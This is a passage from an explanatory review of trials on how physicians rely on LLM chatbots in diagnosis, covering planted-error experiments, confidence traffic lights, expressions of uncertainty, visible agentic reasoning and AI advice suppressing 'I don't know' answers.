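One possible reason is underreliance, if a physician who had already settled on a diagnosis ignored a better one from the chatbot. Another is that she asked only a narrow question and never saw the chatbot's best answer. A doctor might be persuaded to accept a good answer by a well-calibrated confidence figure, but the figure could not help her ask for that answer in the first place. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial with somewhat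 more favourable results, in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and suggests that the benefits may be larger when physicians are trained in AI.

### Does training protect physicians from a chatbot's mistakes?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

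The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the loss was confined to those cases, it averaged about 28 points on them. As in the mammography experiment, part of the gap may be due to correct advice raising scores.

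Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents with a precise figure instead of a written recommendation. The residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging patients, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" given as a percentage with a short interpretation. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the correct answers. The stated risk was deliberately wrong in half of the 300 assessments, typically by about 41 percentage points.

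Residents chose the right plan, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 84.0% of assessments when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of this difference came from the ten early-stage residents, whose rate fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The rate for the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). Even the early-stage residents had less confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4 for the correct ones. Among the advanced residents, the median fell from 5 to 1.

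The study claims that residents recognised what they saw but deferred to the AI on what to do about it. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents still chose the correct BI-RADS category 93 times, but in 18 of these assessments (19.4%) their plan matched the AI's mistake. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report the reverse combination, a wrong category with the right plan, in only 4.3% of evaluations.

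The second figure is inconsistent with the study's own totals. Residents chose the right plan 101 times when the estimate was wrong. If 18 of the 93 correct categories went with a wrong plan, at most 75 assessments had both right, so at least 26 of the 101 correct plans, or 17% of the 150 assessments, went with a wrong category. Mismatches were common in both directions, and inexperienced residents probably produce some of them without any AI. The fall in correct plans among early-stage residents is much better evidence of overreliance than the 19.4%.

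### Can a traffic light help?

A second trial from Pakistan comes closer than any of the experiments with imaging software to isolating the effect of showing confidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and the option of consulting the same ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation.

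The light depended on confidence ratings from three language models made by different companies, not on how confident ChatGPT sounded. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 80% of the time and the three ratings are 90%, 75% and 60%, the average is 75% and the light is red.

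Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the trial didn't test the accuracy figure and the light separately, so either could have produced the gain. The main score also combines the cases with right and wrong advice, so physicians may have rejected more of the planted errors or may have worked more carefully on every case.

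The light may have worked better in the trial than it would in a clinic. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three models were checking for mistakes they might never have made themselves. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may well make it too. Their ratings would then stay high, and the doctor would see an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

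### Does it matter how a chatbot expresses doubt?

A chatbot can also state its uncertainty in its answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine that replied in sentences. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with them less often and were more accurate, though they still followed some wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues add that an impersonal phrase, "there is an uncertainty, but", worked less well.

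Phrases like "I'm not sure" are useful only if they appear more often before wrong answers than before right ones. A developer could easily have a chatbot write "I'm not sure" before every answer, but doctors would soon learn to skip it. Until then, it would lead them to reject good answers along with bad ones.

One chatbot answer can contain a dozen claims, some much better supported than others. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty, using 192 participants and eight medical questions too hard for most laypeople. Everyone saw the same prewritten answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw each word shaded according to its token probability.

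More detail did not make people more careful, and none of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked verified. The other two displays did not increase agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. When each step had a score, people also searched the web and opened the supplied links less often. They seem to have used the scores instead of checking, although such scores are meant to show what to check.

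The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The word shading used token probabilities, while the other two displays used figures the model had stated. The displays also looked different. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level requires its own method in practice, but the source of the numbers could still explain some of the results.

### Is visible reasoning a sign of reliability?

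Some language models now search the medical literature, use a clinical calculator or examine part of an image without being told to, and they show these steps to the user. Developers call this agentic AI. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three American physicians judged the output of OpenAI's o3 with and without these tools, and of the older GPT-4o. They did not know which model had produced which answer. The 315 cases, each with an image, came mostly from medical examinations and textbooks.

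Physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases, most often because it cited guidelines or other literature. But that version was right in only about 110 cases, even though the models could name up to five possibilities for each. In at least 155 cases, then, physicians preferred reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. Citations and visible steps let a doctor check the work, but they were a poor sign that the answer was correct.

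Yan and colleagues also report 23.9% overreliance on the version with tools, and 4.6% rejection of its correct answers. Both figures come from physicians ranking the three models' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, not from decisions. A wrong answer in first place (49 of them) counted as overreliance, and a correct answer in second or third place (5) counted as rejection. But one answer always had to come first. Both versions of o3 were wrong in at least 135 cases, and in any of these where GPT-4o was also wrong, the physician had to "rely" on a mistake. The ranking also inflated the 52.9% rejection rate for the version without tools, because when both versions were right, at least one had to be "rejected".

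The form of an explanation can also affect the diagnoses clinicians actually make. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. According to the summary in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. A chatbot's list resembles a *prediction set* but has no guaranteed *coverage*, and a radiologist may assume that it must include the correct diagnosis.

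Physicians may also be slow to notice that one model is better than another. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 evaluators with different levels of medical expertise rated language models' analyses of nine cases. The models' perceived ability rose with their scores on medical tests, but by less and less as the scores increased.

In everyday care, a chatbot's influence can be too small to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which software could barely tell which notes came from physicians who had a chatbot's help. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. That seems right, but physicians could have written the same notes whether they found the chatbot's summary correct or never read it.

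### Do people stop saying "I don't know"?

A doctor who admits that she doesn't know can ask a colleague or order a test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that access to AI advice made people much less willing to admit that they didn't know. The preprint covers five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered difficult questions and could always decline. The participants were not clinicians, and the questions were not medical.

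According to IBM Think, the questions were about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. They were also more confident with AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a rise from 30% to 76%, although the preprint's abstract says only that confidence nearly doubled.

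If the accuracy figures count every question, people working alone answered wrongly about a third of the time, and people with AI did so nearly nine times out of ten. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because anyone who followed the AI would be wrong. More importantly, people with AI hardly ever declined to answer, even when they hadn't asked for its advice. Small rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made people follow the AI less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people working alone.

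A clinician may behave differently, because she has professional knowledge to compare with the advice and a mistake could injure someone. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not test whether a label showing the AI's uncertainty would have restored people's willingness to decline. The result suggests that future trials could measure how often clinicians refer a patient or ask for help, with and without a chatbot. Accuracy on a written case doesn't capture this if the physician has to give a diagnosis.

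### What carries over from other medical software?

Several findings about imaging and risk software seem to hold for chatbots. Wrong advice lowers physicians' performance, less experienced doctors are more vulnerable to it, and a doctor with access to an accurate system can still do much worse than the system alone. A hospital can also recalibrate a chatbot's stated percentages using data from its own patients, as it would any other confidence score. It would need to repeat this whenever the developer updated the model or the hospital changed the prompt, because either could change how often answers stated with 80% confidence are correct.

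Conformal prediction is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose answers aren't limited to a fixed list of diagnoses and also include claims about causes, tests and drugs. Developers would have to decide which answers mean the same thing and which claims the method's guarantee should cover.

None of these trials measured how a chatbot's own stated confidence changed the number of right and wrong answers clinicians accepted. The traffic-light trial came closest, but its ratings came from a panel of models. The studies of first-person doubt and word-by-word shading apparently recruited members of the public, so it is unclear whether physicians would respond the same way. RadLE 2.0 measured how well models decline to answer, but it didn't test what clinicians do when a model declines.

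Researchers have rarely tested back-and-forth conversation. In most of these experiments, participants read answers prepared in advance. In a clinic, a doctor can ask the chatbot "Are you sure?", as she might ask a colleague. The chatbot will reply fluently whether it is correcting a mistake, defending one or abandoning a correct diagnosis, and she would need other evidence to tell which.
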